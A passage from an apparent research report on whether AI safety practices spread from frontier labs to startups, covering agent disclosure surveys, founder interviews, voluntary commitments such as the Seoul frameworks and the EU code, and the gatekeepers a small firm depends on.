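The rise in safety policies to 50% is partly a result of differences between the two samples. The first included 18 academic projects, which seldom have a corporate safety policy. Even if all 13 policies belonged to companies, that would be 27% of the 49 company products. To get into the second index, an agent needed heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer of recognised importance. A developer could meet the last condition by signing the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework, so the index favoured companies that were likely to have a safety policy.

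Outside testing barely rose, even though the second sample favoured large and prominent developers. The three agents with documented outside tests were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Staufer and colleagues found no information about such testing for 23 agents and no safety framework for ten. As with model cards, the general document was more common than the specific work. A safety framework can cover every product a company sells, whereas an outside test examines a particular one.

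Documented compliance standards, such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, were more common than either. Only five of the 30 agents had none, and four of those came from China. Among the 25 agents from companies outside China, 24 had a documented standard and 14 had a safety framework. Business customers often ask for proof of compliance before they buy, so even a reluctant company has a reason to get it. If frontier labs' example influenced companies more than customer demand did, safety frameworks should have been at least as common.

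Compliance certifications do not show that an agent behaves safely, because a company can protect customer records well and still sell an agent that sends every customer the wrong email. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, documented several such certifications for its Breeze agents. It also hired a firm to try to break into the system, but published neither the method nor the results.

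### Building on three model families

Almost all of the 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Besides those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine agents let customers choose between model suppliers. As with the homework helper, much of the caution in these products therefore comes from the lab that trained the model.

When companies build on the same lab's model, they can appear to follow a shared norm, and gaps in their own safety work can be hidden. The lab tests its model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the actions it can take without asking. A model that gives sensible answers in a chat window may do damage when connected to a company's payment system. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents written for the agent itself in only four cases, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.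 The companies that bought their models from these labs had published nothing comparable.

Some platforms leave safeguards to their customers. Zapier and Salesforce, which let businesses assemble their own agents, offered optional guardrails and published little about any protections that were always on. OpenAI's AgentKit did much the same. Mensch had defended a similar division of responsibility for Mistral in 2023. A startup with the same arrangement might be following OpenAI's permissive example, but it might just as easily have chosen it because it was cheap.

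Neither index represents small firms well. The 2025 criteria excluded most companies worth less than $1 billion unless their product was already famous. They also excluded agents that do only one kind of work, so a startup selling an agent for lawyers or vets would not qualify, whatever its size. The earlier index was broader, but Casper and colleagues found that the few formally tested systems came mostly from large companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The firms in these samples probably disclose more than a typical startup does, so the true figures for startups are probably lower.

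Both surveys measured disclosure, and a company may test its product without publishing anything about it. A small startup that tests every new version but keeps the results private would look the same in these surveys as one that tests nothing. Large companies have staff to write policies and answer researchers' emails. Casper and colleagues sent developers their draft entries and heard back from 36%. Staufer and colleagues heard back from 23%, and only four developers sent substantive comments. They therefore distinguish "none found" from "none", and use "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist.

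## What do founders report about the pressures on them?

Repository pages and product surveys show which practices startups adopt, but seldom why. Several research teams have asked founders and their staff for their reasons. Most of the answers predate ChatGPT, and they concern ethical principles and working habits, not decisions about who gets a model and when. They are more useful for showing which outsiders a founder has to please, and whether large technology companies are among them.

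### Principles that cost money

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021 for *Ethical AI Development*. They contacted 3,790 firms worldwide, and 225 (about 6%) responded. The firms had 36 employees on average. Of the 160 in the main analysis, 93 (58%) said they had a set of ethical AI principles. Such principles typically include instructions for staff to look for bias in data and algorithms, and some rule out certain kinds of data or customers.

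The team also asked whether the principles had ever led to a loss. Because of their principles, 37 of the 93 firms that had them (40%) had turned down business, 33 (35%) had stopped using some of their training data and 10 (11%) had dismissed an employee. (*Ethics and AI Startups*, a 2021 summary of the survey by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, gives 9% for refused business and 30% for dismissals, but seems to have swapped the two.) Refusing a customer can be a big sacrifice for a firm of this size. But these were yes-or-no questions, so a startup that ignored one dubious enquiry counts the same as one that gave up its largest contract.

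The survey's response rate was 6%, so the firms that answered may differ from those that did not. To address this, Bessen and colleagues used Heckman's selection method, which estimates how likely each kind of firm was to respond, based here on age and location, and corrects the main analysis accordingly. They also used matching, weighting the firms so that those with and without principles were alike in age, size and the share based in the United States. Neither method can correct for something the team did not record, such as a founder's interest in ethics. But the survey also covered data, customers and privacy law, so it probably did not attract only people with strong views on ethics.

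Firms in California were much less likely to respond, and only 11 firms in the sample were based there. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so the survey provides little evidence about the startups most likely to employ their former staff or share their investors.

A later version, Impink's *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (2024), has more responses (376 from 4,593 firms, a rate of 8%) but a similar result, with 59% of respondents having principles. *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that almost 80% of startups had taken at least one action in favour of ethics. That figure is weak evidence of concern for ethics, because the most common action in Impink's figures, at 62%, was hiring a woman or someone from an under-represented minority as a programmer. A firm might do that simply because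 that person was the best applicant.

### Did the tie or the principles come first?

Startups that worked with another technology firm to get data were more likely than other startups to have principles, and more likely to have given something up because of them. The table shows these differences in percentage points. It also shows them for startups with experience of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, meaning those that had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply.

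| | Data-sharing tie | GDPR experience |
|---|---|---|
| Had ethical principles | 23 | 24 |
| Refused business because of them | 23 | 8 (could be chance) |
| Dropped training data | 15 | 18 |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 5 (could be chance) |

The tied startups refused business more often partly because more of them had principles to act on. Even among startups with principles, though, the published figures imply that about half of the tied ones had refused business, compared with about a quarter of the untied ones.

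Bessen and colleagues conclude that large technology firms have created norms that startups often cite and follow. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. The first column comes from a question about collaboration with "other technology firms" that did not specify their size, so a tie to another startup would also count. In Impink's larger sample, 48% of startups shared data with a technology firm, but only 15% did so with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to the 2021 summary, startups with ties to companies like these were also more likely to have principles, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. None of the published questions was about where founders got their principles.

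By the same figures, about 55% of the startups with principles had a data-sharing tie, compared with about 31% of those without. The principles may have come first, since a large company that worries about its own liability might prefer to share data with startups that already have them. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that they make no causal assumptions. A third factor could also explain both the principles and the tie. For example, a startup that sells to hospitals may need a partner's data to train its model and written principles to reassure its customers.

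Even after matching, the direction of cause remains uncertain. The team matched firms with principles to firms without them, whereas a test of the tie's effect would match firms with a tie to similar firms without one. This choice made little practical difference, since the gap was 23 points both before and after the adjustments.

The team surveyed each firm once and asked whether it had principles, but not when it wrote them. Those dates would help show whether a data partner influenced the startup. If a startup published its principles in 2018 and signed its first data agreement in 2020, it probably did not learn to have principles from that partner. The founders might still have written them in the hope of winning such a partner. The large company would then have influenced the startup as a supplier with conditions, rather than as an example of good conduct.

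The sacrifices make it less likely that the tied startups adopted their principles only for show. But a firm that gets more data from partners also has more data to drop, and its partners may insist that it do so. Experience with the GDPR predicts having principles as well as the tie does, which also weakens the case for imitation. The two are barely correlated (0.07), so neither is simply a proxy for the other.

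### What investors reward

The versions of the survey seem to give conflicting results about investors. According to the 2021 summary, earlier funding was unrelated to having principles. In the abstract of the March 2022 paper, startups with earlier funding from institutional investors, beyond the first "seed" stage, were more likely to have them. But in the paper's results, startups with such investors were 25 points less likely to have principles.

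The abstract's claim about funding appears to rest on a model that combines whether a startup had raised money by the end of 2019 with whether it had institutional investors. Startups with both were about 30 percentage points more likely to have principles than those that had raised money by then but had no institutional investors. They were still about 17 points less likely to have principles than startups with neither. The July 2022 abstract of *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) omits the claim about funding.

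Impink then looked at money that startups raised later. Having principles made no difference, but startups that had dropped data, refused business or hired minority programmers raised more. This is compatible with the earlier results, which covered money raised before those decisions. Investors may have been rewarding actions that required a sacrifice and ignoring statements that did not. Alternatively, the startups that could afford to refuse a customer may already have been doing well and would have raised more anyway.

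Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American firms, mostly in healthcare, business analytics and fitness. Many described an unusual form of decoupling, in which a firm's work is more careful than its marketing. They said they took great care with their data and tests, but made exaggerated claims about AI in their advertising because investors and customers expected it.

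Two entrepreneurs described pressure to report high accuracy. One said the figure had to be at least 90%. If a model fell short when a right answer anywhere in its top three guesses counted as correct, the firm could count the top five instead, because people were satisfied once they saw a nine. The other had trained a model on varied data as a safeguard, so that it would work for more kinds of people. Its accuracy then looked worse than that of competitors who had tested on uniform data, and the company lost credibility with the people it needed to impress.

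Hopkins and Booth (2021) report something similar in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, where an investor and an executive at a diagnostics startup both described teams that used accuracy figures to satisfy investors. Hopkins and Booth warn that this can lead a team to put off collecting more diverse data. Investors can therefore discourage a test they don't understand, even if they don't object to it.

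Some founders resisted pressure from investors and clients. One of Winecoff and Watkins's interviewees looked for investors who would accept losing sales for the sake of shared values, and had refused client requests that made the company uncomfortable. Five mentioned crowdfunding, which raises small sums from many people and leaves the founders in control. Several had avoided venture capital because they thought it would push them to grow too fast or seek publicity too early. These choices were easier because investors in the field approach founders ("they find you", one said), and another founder admitted that being able to decline money was a luxury.

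Founders have a reason to describe themselves as careful scientists surrounded by people who want hype. Winecoff and Watkins relied only on what founders told them, and found some of the founders through professional contacts. They do not present the 23 as typical. But the stories about accuracy are more believable because they are not especially flattering to the people who told them.

### Large companies as suppliers and rivals

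When Winecoff and Watkins's interviewees did talk about large technology companies, they often spoke of them as a source of technology for their own products. Many adapted models that someone else had already trained, as the invented veterinary company does. One described building on advances "being driven by the Googles of the world".

Startups that adapt the same model can also share its flaws. If fifty firms use an image model that recognises some faces worse than others, all fifty products may have the same flaw, even if none of the founders noticed it or thought it acceptable.

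Startups could also treat large companies as examples to avoid, as EleutherAI had done with OpenAI. Three of the entrepreneurs contrasted their own approach to privacy with that of companies such as Facebook, whose conduct the group generally thought reprehensible.

Hopkins and Booth's 17 interviews, 12 of them with people at startups, show large companies putting pressure on startups through their products. Two language-teaching startups found that users expected translations at least as good as Google Translate's. The startups could not match that quality or afford to pay Google for access to its system, so both offered narrower products than they had planned and may have lost users as a result. Google had raised the standard for translation quality, but that standard did not cover how a company should test for errors or bias. A small firm that has to spend more on translation quality has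 less left for that testing.

Nearly every organisation in the study worried about releasing a biased model. None had what it considered an effective way to evaluate fairness, although one was looking into model cards. A startup that analysed videos of dogs could not afford to train its model several times and pick the best version, which Hopkins and Booth describe as a common precaution at large companies. It kept a record of every version of its data and models only because Google had given it free cloud storage. Google made this good practice possible by paying for it, whether or not the startup saw Google as an example to follow.

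Where firms could not test thoroughly, some relied on users to catch mistakes. The executive at the diagnostics startup considered errors low-risk because a doctor would make the final decision, and the worst outcome was a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. The patient might not consider that low-risk. People also tend to defer to a model's answer even when they would have done better alone, as Hopkins and Booth point out. Mistral's Arthur Mensch later defended a similar position, so founders did not need the example of Mistral or another lab to think of it.

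### Competing for researchers

Employees can also put pressure on a company, particularly if they are hard to replace. Ahmed and Jia (2024) argue in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* that AI scientists tend to favour responsible AI principles, and that companies competing to hire them adopt such principles to attract them. This is close to the pressure from professions that DiMaggio and Powell described.

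Ahmed and Jia had research assistants search the web for the principles of 8,734 firms that held an AI patent or had advertised at least five AI jobs in 2019. Firms that had advertised more AI jobs requiring a PhD were more likely to have published principles. Each one-unit rise in the logarithmic measure of this demand went with 22% higher odds, equivalent to a chance of about 6% instead of 5%. The link held for jobs in deep learning, where scientists were scarcest, but not for other AI jobs, which fits the idea that scientists' bargaining power matters.

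Although the list is large, the result provides little evidence about startups. The main regressions require financial data from Compustat, which mostly covers companies listed on a stock exchange, so they use only 496 observations. Firms that do a lot of AI research may also adopt principles because they are more aware of the risks. Ahmed and Jia think bargaining power is the better explanation, partly because the amount of research no longer mattered once they accounted for demand for deep-learning scientists.

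Their search found published principles at only 125 of the 8,734 firms, or 1.4%, and 86 of the 125 were public companies. Bessen and colleagues had found principles at 58% of startups, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the 8,734 firms did hardly any AI research, and the assistants counted only principles in English on a company's official website or blog. A founder answering a survey could count an internal document, or a few rules that everyone in a small office knows.

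If most startups keep their principles private, other startups cannot easily copy them. Published principles come mainly from large companies, so a founder looking for an example would probably find one of theirs. These principles closely resemble one another, and their main themes are privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. But the resemblance is weak evidence that companies copied each other, because governments and non-profits had published principles on the same themes.

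Founders may also think that a large company's standards don't apply to them. Ahmed and Jia note that observers tend to hold large technology firms to a stricter standard than startups, so the large firms have to move more slowly. If founders, investors and journalists all share that expectation, a lab can be strict for years without startups feeling obliged to do the same.

### Findings since the boom

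*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the 2026 review of 161 papers published up to August 2025, finds that people who work on AI have become more aware of its ethical problems. Before about 2023, bias testing was mostly done by a few enthusiasts when they had time. Later studies more often describe set procedures, specialised jobs, and the use of free testing tools from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google.

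This progress does not seem to have reached startups equally. The review cites six papers in which startups had more trouble than large companies in getting support for such work. Large companies' guidance can also be hard to use, so a startup might fully accept a norm without knowing how to apply it. The review describes a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, in which organisations struggled to apply guidelines from major technology companies because the advice did not correspond to particular stages of development.

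The review lists four things that might persuade managers to support this work: making it easier, long-term profit and reputation, demand from users, and present or future laws. The list does not include the example of other companies, though that could affect what a firm thinks its reputation requires. Employees in the United States and Britain often became aware of these issues through their own company's policies and public debate, while Europeans frequently mentioned EU law. The role of company policies gives large companies some indirect influence through employees who leave to start firms, but the review does not track people between companies.

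Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 papers, and only two reported controlled experiments, so researchers still depend heavily on what people say about themselves. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. According to the review, it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI.

There are two reasons to expect differences. In the 2021 survey, startups that used neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, were less likely than others to have principles. Bessen and colleagues suggest that these firms need more data and may be less willing to give any up. A startup that builds on a lab's API, like the one with the homework helper, may also have no training data of its own to drop, though it could still refuse a customer on principle.

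## Do voluntary commitments reach firms outside the frontier agreements?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would test, secure and document their models. This was the first major frontier agreement, meaning a set of commitments that a government seeks mainly from the largest developers. Such an agreement could influence a startup that signs it, or one that only reads it and concludes that this is how responsible developers behave. Researchers have mostly studied the signatories. Several were young firms well behind the frontier, so this research at least shows what happens when a smaller company makes the same promises as a frontier lab.

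### A change of wording in September 2023

The first seven companies to sign the voluntary commitments were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the startup Inflection. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), to protect unreleased weights, to reward people who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do.

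The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September signers, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

Under the July wording, a company like Cohere could have signed and kept releasing models weaker than GPT-4 without doing anything new. The September wording covered its next flagship model, even if OpenAI had been selling a better one for a year.

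Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale, with the industry's best model at 100 and a startup's best at 40. Under the September wording, the startup has promised to red-team a new model at 45, although anyone can already use one more than twice as capable. Under the July wording, a lab could release a model at 95 without having promised anything about it.

Neither version has much effect on a company that builds on someone else's model. The four people with the homework helper have never produced a model, so they have no best model to exceed. The thirty-person legal company would have had duties from its second model onwards if it had been invited to sign. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for seeking essentially the same commitments from companies with very different roles. Protecting model weights, for example, means little to a company that largely doesn't develop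 models, and it also meant less to Stability, which had built its reputation on publishing its weights.

### Does size explain the scores?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its public documents satisfied by the end of 2024. The mean score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other signers averaged 40.7%.

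These two gaps overlap almost entirely, because the Forum's six members are the July signers other than Inflection. Inflection signed early but scored 36.7%, below the average for September signers. Its score is hard to interpret, however, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, and the remaining company may have had priorities other than documenting its commitments.

Two companies' scores differ between the paper's text and its table. Palantir and Scale AI both score 36.7% in the text, but 47% and 40% respectively in the table. The table's figures are probably right, because only they reproduce the published averages. Palantir's two scores differ by three indicators. This matches the number of indicators for weight security, on which Palantir has no points in the text and full marks in the table. Using the text's figures would lower the average for companies outside the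 Forum by only about one point.

The table's figures allow a comparison by age and size.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, in the Forum | Anthropic, OpenAI | 81.7% |
| Large, in the Forum | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 70.8% |
| Young, outside the Forum | Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI | 39.2% |
| Large, outside the Forum | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce | 41.7% |

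Company size explains little of the 34-point gap between Forum members and other companies. Outside the Forum, the young companies scored only 2.5 points lower than the large ones, or about eight points lower excluding Apple, which had signed just five months before the scoring. Inside the Forum, the two young companies scored higher than the large ones.

But Anthropic and OpenAI had raised billions of dollars, and investors had valued each of the other four young companies at $1 billion or more. The scores therefore cannot show how a startup with eight staff would have done.

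Most of the higher scorers made frontier models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. A company that trains the most capable models has its own reasons to test whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and that testing also counted toward meeting the commitments. Cohere's lower score may reflect the differences between its business and OpenAI's as much as how well it kept its commitments.

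Forum membership also earned companies some points directly. Seven got credit for belonging to a group that shares information on risks, mostly because they were in the Forum. These points account for only a small part of the gap, but a startup outside the Forum also misses the shared information and the guidance that the Forum writes with its members.

Some individual indicators separate the groups more sharply than the totals do.

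| Practice with public evidence | Forum members (6) | Large companies outside (6) | Young companies outside (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the model's capabilities | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Red-teaming by staff | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports safety evaluations | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises them. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each documented red-teaming by outsiders. But no company outside the Forum reported safety evaluation results, which most model cards on Hugging Face also lack.

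Other points required no effort. Every company got one point for joining a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Companies with no audio or image models also got all four points for watermarking, because they had nothing to watermark. Cohere got five of its 13 points in these two ways.

Like the agent surveys, the scores measure what companies disclose, although only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. The documents were also hard to judge. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their decisions, and the whole team discussed and settled the rest.

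A bigger problem in judging influence is that nobody scored these companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. AI21 sold language models much like Cohere's, and Midjourney competed with Stability, but neither AI21 nor Midjourney signed. If AI21 scored as well as Cohere, Cohere's signature might have made no difference, or the commitments might have influenced both companies. Scores from before July 2023 would help distinguish these possibilities.

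### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen organisations signed them and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The signers promised to decide in advance what levels of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

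Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). By November 2025, at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as at the start of that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The 12 companies named in that report had all signed the Seoul commitments.

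Frameworks therefore spread from Anthropic to other signers, but apparently not to companies that had made no promise, though a small firm could have published one without these researchers noticing. Many startups, like the eight-person veterinary company, also have no reason to publish one, because the frameworks concern catastrophes such as biological attacks.

Eight signers had not published a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

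Seven of the 20 signers were young companies behind the frontier: 01.AI, Cohere, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu. Only Cohere and Magic had published a framework, compared with ten of the other 13 signers. This gap is much larger than the one between young and older companies in the White House scores. Signing at a summit brings publicity and requires almost nothing of a company that day, whereas writing a framework takes staff time and gives critics a standard to hold the company to.

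Magic, which builds AI models for programmers, is the best example of a startup that followed through. It published its framework in 2024, before Meta, Microsoft or Amazon did, and no law required it to. The format had come from a frontier lab, so Magic's decision fits norm contagion reasonably well. But Magic had also made a public promise by then, so it may have published the framework to keep that promise rather than because it believed every responsible developer should have one.

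### What the smaller signers wrote

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest.

Naver is a large South Korean internet company, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Having money also did not guarantee a detailed plan. Elon Musk's xAI scored 5% for how it would reduce risks, less than Magic's 8% or Cohere's 12%. Cohere also got the same partial credit as Microsoft for mentioning a role similar to a chief risk officer, which most of the companies did not mention.

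Copying a better framework would have taken little effort. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the 12 had already published. Cohere could have copied whole passages from Anthropic, as a developer attaches a ready-made licence to a model, and a startup that only wanted to look responsible might well have done so.

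Cohere instead rejected part of the labs' approach. It excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves, from its framework, arguing that research on these risks used immature methods and often lacked a clear account of how harm would occur. In Oliver's terms, this is compromise with some defiance, because Cohere accepted that a developer should have a framework but not the labs' view of what belongs in it. That position is defensible for a company whose models trail the best ones, although Cohere's low score also reflects how little it promised to do about the risks it did include.

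A high score doesn't mean that a company keeps its promises, and frontier labs have broken some of theirs. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. A small firm with a short framework might be more careful in practice than a lab with a long one. But most of the smaller signers made few commitments that outsiders could check or hold them to.

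METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which makes it easier for smaller developers to write their own, but not to run the tests that a serious framework would require.

### Why have the Chinese signers published nothing?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and none has published the framework it promised, according to Zhang and colleagues. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, co-wrote a framework with Tse and colleagues, but that framework gives general advice and is not a policy for Zhipu's own models.

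The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework from Z.AI or Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its panel graded every company harshly. The panel called Z.AI's strategy of deferring to government guidance on extreme risks "complete passivity". It also considered Z.AI more transparent than its Chinese peers, and Z.AI answered the institute's survey, unlike Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

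Chinese startups may care more about what other Chinese companies and their own regulators expect. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories included DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which had signed at Seoul. All 17 promised to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. Another five companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

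These promises resemble those made in Seoul, but that is weak evidence that the norms spread, since China already required safety assessments of many public AI services. A Chinese startup that tests its model before release could be obeying its regulator, keeping a domestic promise or following a foreign lab. Few companies publish enough to show which. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

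Mistral may have a safety framework that it has not made public. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories that develop the most powerful models to submit such a framework to the EU's AI Office. Submitting one would not satisfy the Seoul commitment, which was to publish it.

### Weaker promises in 2026

The labs that wrote the first frameworks have since loosened them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone may fall behind competitors without making the world safer. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

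If a startup dropped its own promise to pause after Anthropic did, that could suggest that a permissive norm is spreading. But so few startups have published frameworks that Magic and Cohere are almost the only candidates. A more likely effect, though harder to observe, is that a company still deciding what to put in its first framework can now leave out a unilateral pause and cite four of the largest developers as precedent.

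The summit in New Delhi that same month brought new startups into an agreement with frontier labs. The Indian developers Sarvam and Soket joined the labs in making the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). The companies committed only to publishing anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improving their testing in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

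Testing in more languages changes release practice and could prevent harm if a model is less reliable in Tamil than in English, but a company that sells AI in India needs such tests anyway to make a good product. The commitments did not cover who should get access to a model or what a developer should do about a dangerous one. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of these topics made it into the official outcome. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a broader shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development.

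### Pledges that small firms could sign

Responsible Innovation Labs, an American non-profit, wrote five commitments for startups and their investors in November 2023. They are to secure support within the company, be transparent, forecast a product's risks and benefits, test it for safety, and keep improving it. None of these depends on how powerful a model is or who trained it, so the company with the homework helper could adopt all five.

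Thirty-five investment firms signed at the launch. They promised to encourage responsible practices in the startups they fund, which is weaker than a startup's promise to adopt them. An investor could make the commitments a condition of funding, but signing did not require it to.

Some investors objected publicly that voluntary commitments would burden young companies. The objection is reasonable for testing, which can have a high fixed cost. It is less convincing for forecasting risks, since four people can spend an afternoon listing the ways a homework helper might harm a child.

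There seems to be no public count of the startups that adopted the commitments, and no documented case of a product changing because of them. The 35 signatures show that many investors wanted to support responsible AI publicly, but they aren't evidence of what happened in the companies those investors own.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human had more success in getting large and small developers to accept the same text. Mistral's pledge, the one with the unfilled placeholder, is based on their April 2024 child-safety principles. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the principles, as did the younger companies Mistral, Stability AI, Metaphysic and Civitai. Civitai hosts image models that people share, so it can remove harmful models made by others. Thorn has since published progress reports from some of the smaller signers, including Civitai. The investors' pledge appears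 to have had less follow-up.

The principles cover a single harm that developers already had strong reasons to prevent, so a small firm's signature is weak evidence that it would accept a general duty to test its models. Their narrow scope does make them more practical, because each signer can work out what it has to do. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave companies different duties based on their roles.

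### Small signers of the EU code

The EU's code for general-purpose AI attracted more small developers than either the White House or the Seoul commitments. Twenty-six companies signed early, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later had 21, plus xAI, which accepted only one of the three chapters. It includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI, as well as much smaller companies such as Pleias, Dweve, Open Hippo, Bria AI and Black Forest Labs.

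These companies have not all made the same commitments. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of a general-purpose model and include a form for documenting the model. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few developers with the most advanced models. Pleias can therefore sign the same code as OpenAI without promising to test for dangerous capabilities. xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

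The code is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a company to show that it meets the legal duties behind it. Pleias and Google would each have had that reason to sign even without knowing what the other was doing. Meta had publicly refused to sign, so the small signers were also not simply following the biggest companies.

A newer EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). That is roughly nine times as many as the general-purpose code. Some of the difference is because the labelling code is open to companies that use generative AI as well as those that develop it. The timing may also have encouraged companies to sign, since the legal duties the code helps them meet took effect on 2 August.

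### A warning from the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried voluntary commitments much earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt. In its first decade, the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that adopted it only on paper.

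In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. King and Lenox had considered whether pressures like those DiMaggio and Powell describe would be enough to improve members' conduct. They concluded that opportunism could overcome those pressures, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

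Their result depended on having a comparison group. If members had cut their pollution by 20% while everyone else cut theirs by 30%, a study of members alone would have found steady progress and might have credited the programme. The research on the White House and Seoul commitments covers only signers, so it could be misleading in the same way. King and Lenox could compare the two groups because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI companies outside the agreements have had no similar duty to report how they test their models.

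The Seoul commitments should be easier to enforce through reputation than Responsible Care was. Measuring a factory's progress takes years of data, but anyone can check in a minute whether a company has published a framework. METR keeps a public list of the signers that have not. Two years after the summit, Z.AI and Mistral, both on the list, still had not published a framework.

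## Which gatekeepers can carry a norm to a small firm?

A startup that has signed no pledge and has no interest in what the labs think still has to find a model, reach customers and collect payment. For each of these it depends on a gatekeeper, a firm that can attach conditions to its help. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory suggests that these conditions will matter most when the startup needs the gatekeeper and cannot replace it.

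Suppose a ten-person company builds a phone app that edits photos to show people in different clothes. Most users will want to see themselves in a jacket before they buy it, but a few will upload a picture of a classmate and ask the app to take the clothes off. The company may have to deal with eight kinds of gatekeeper.

| Gatekeeper | How it checks | What it can withhold | How a startup escapes |
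|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Filters, logs, staff who read flagged requests | The model | Another supplier, or open weights |
| Open-weight licensor | Mostly complaints | Permission to use the model | Ignoring the licence |
| Hosting site | Reports from users, searches | The download page | Another host, or its own server |
| App store | Review before launch, complaints afterwards | The listing | A website |
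| Payment processor | Review of the firm's business | Card payments | Another processor, bank transfers, cryptocurrency |
| Large customer | Questionnaires, auditors' certificates | The contract | Less demanding customers |
| Investor | Questions before investing | Money | Another investor |
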